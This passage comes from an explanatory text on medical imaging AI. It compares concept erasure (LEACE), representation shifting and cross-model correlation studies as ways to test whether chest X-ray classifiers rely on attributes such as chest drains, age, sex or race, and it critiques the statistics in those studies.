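He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are correlated, no erasure that preserves a linear task signal can equalise the attribute's means both overall and within each diagnosis. After LEACE, drains were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the means only within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear detection performance lost with LEACE, and the information about drains remaining within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of the amount LEACE left. It needs labels for both the diagnosis and the drains and, like LEACE, protects only against linear classifiers on the data used to fit it.

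Kumar and colleagues recommend running any removal method on a classifier known not to use the attribute, to check that its behaviour doesn't change. They also propose a test without removal, which compares the classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on cases that go against the correlation, such as a collapsed lung without a drain. A large shortfall suggests that the classifier relies on the attribute or on something closely tied to it.

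### Shifting the representation

Erasure is also hard to interpret for attributes such as sex. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only in a disease-detection task, where a symptom can be absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for gender and occupation, because changing them means replacing one value with another. LEACE gives both groups the same average, which may not resemble any real case.

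Shifting a man's vector by the difference between the group means comes closer to measuring how the output would change if the patient were a woman. With a linear output layer, the change is exactly $w^\top\Delta$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar use of patching, which copies only the component along the probe's directions from one run to another. This patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, while erasure tests whether the network needs it.

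The size of the shift matters, because a large enough shift in almost any direction can change an output. Shifting by the actual difference between the groups avoids exaggerating the effect, and shifts of the same size in other directions show how unusual that effect is. Confounders such as age still matter, so the researcher should match the groups before calculating the difference. Editing the input gives clearer evidence where possible, as in the artificial text task. A researcher could edit a chest drain out of an X-ray, but there is no obvious way to edit the patient's race.

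### Encoding and fairness gaps across many models

Another approach is to compare many models and check whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups more unequally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*) trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from one Boston hospital (the MIMIC-CXR dataset), varying the task, settings and training method. They measured encoding with a linear probe, and fairness by the difference between groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the "no finding" label, that error is calling a sick patient healthy, and for the other labels it is missing the disease.

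The two measures were strongly correlated:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between probe AUC and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | age | 0.82 |
| No finding | sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | sex | 0.59 |

The p-values imply that each correlation comes from roughly 24 to 34 models, not thousands. Some of these models probably differ only in their random starting weights, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

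All the models for a given task were tested on the same patients, so differences between patients can't by themselves explain why some models had larger gaps than others. But a training setting could affect both measures. For example, stronger regularisation might make a network encode less of everything and also make its scores vary less between groups. The correlation also can't show that a particular model uses the attribute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode demographic information without using it.

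Changing the training method gives somewhat better evidence of cause. With ordinary training to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several methods for correcting shortcuts closed this gap with little loss of overall performance. One was adversarial removal of the attribute, but another, GroupDRO, gives more weight to groups with high error without trying to remove the attribute. Reducing the gap therefore doesn't require erasing the attribute from the representation.

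The improvements did not transfer reliably to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five external datasets and compared each model's fairness there with its fairness on the original data. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the external datasets. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

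For example, another model, trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding", had almost the same false-positive rate for women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The network's weights had not changed, so the gap came from applying them to new patients and images.

Choosing the model whose representation predicted the attribute least well led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. This result is an average over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap, which is some evidence in its favour despite the failures that Kumar and colleagues report.

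The p-values for these comparisons, as low as $10^{-117}$, greatly overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 results per method can't produce a value that small, so the test must have compared the 1,000 resampled averages. Drawing more resamples would lower the p-value further without adding any data. The 42 combinations also aren't independent, because they share five datasets and overlapping groups of patients.

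Yang and colleagues accept some uses of demographic attributes. Sex, for example, is a causal factor in breast cancer, and they argue that a model's reliance on it should match its true effect on the disease. Race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through poverty, and that link can change between places and over time. Using race could therefore improve a model's predictions at one hospital and cause errors at another.
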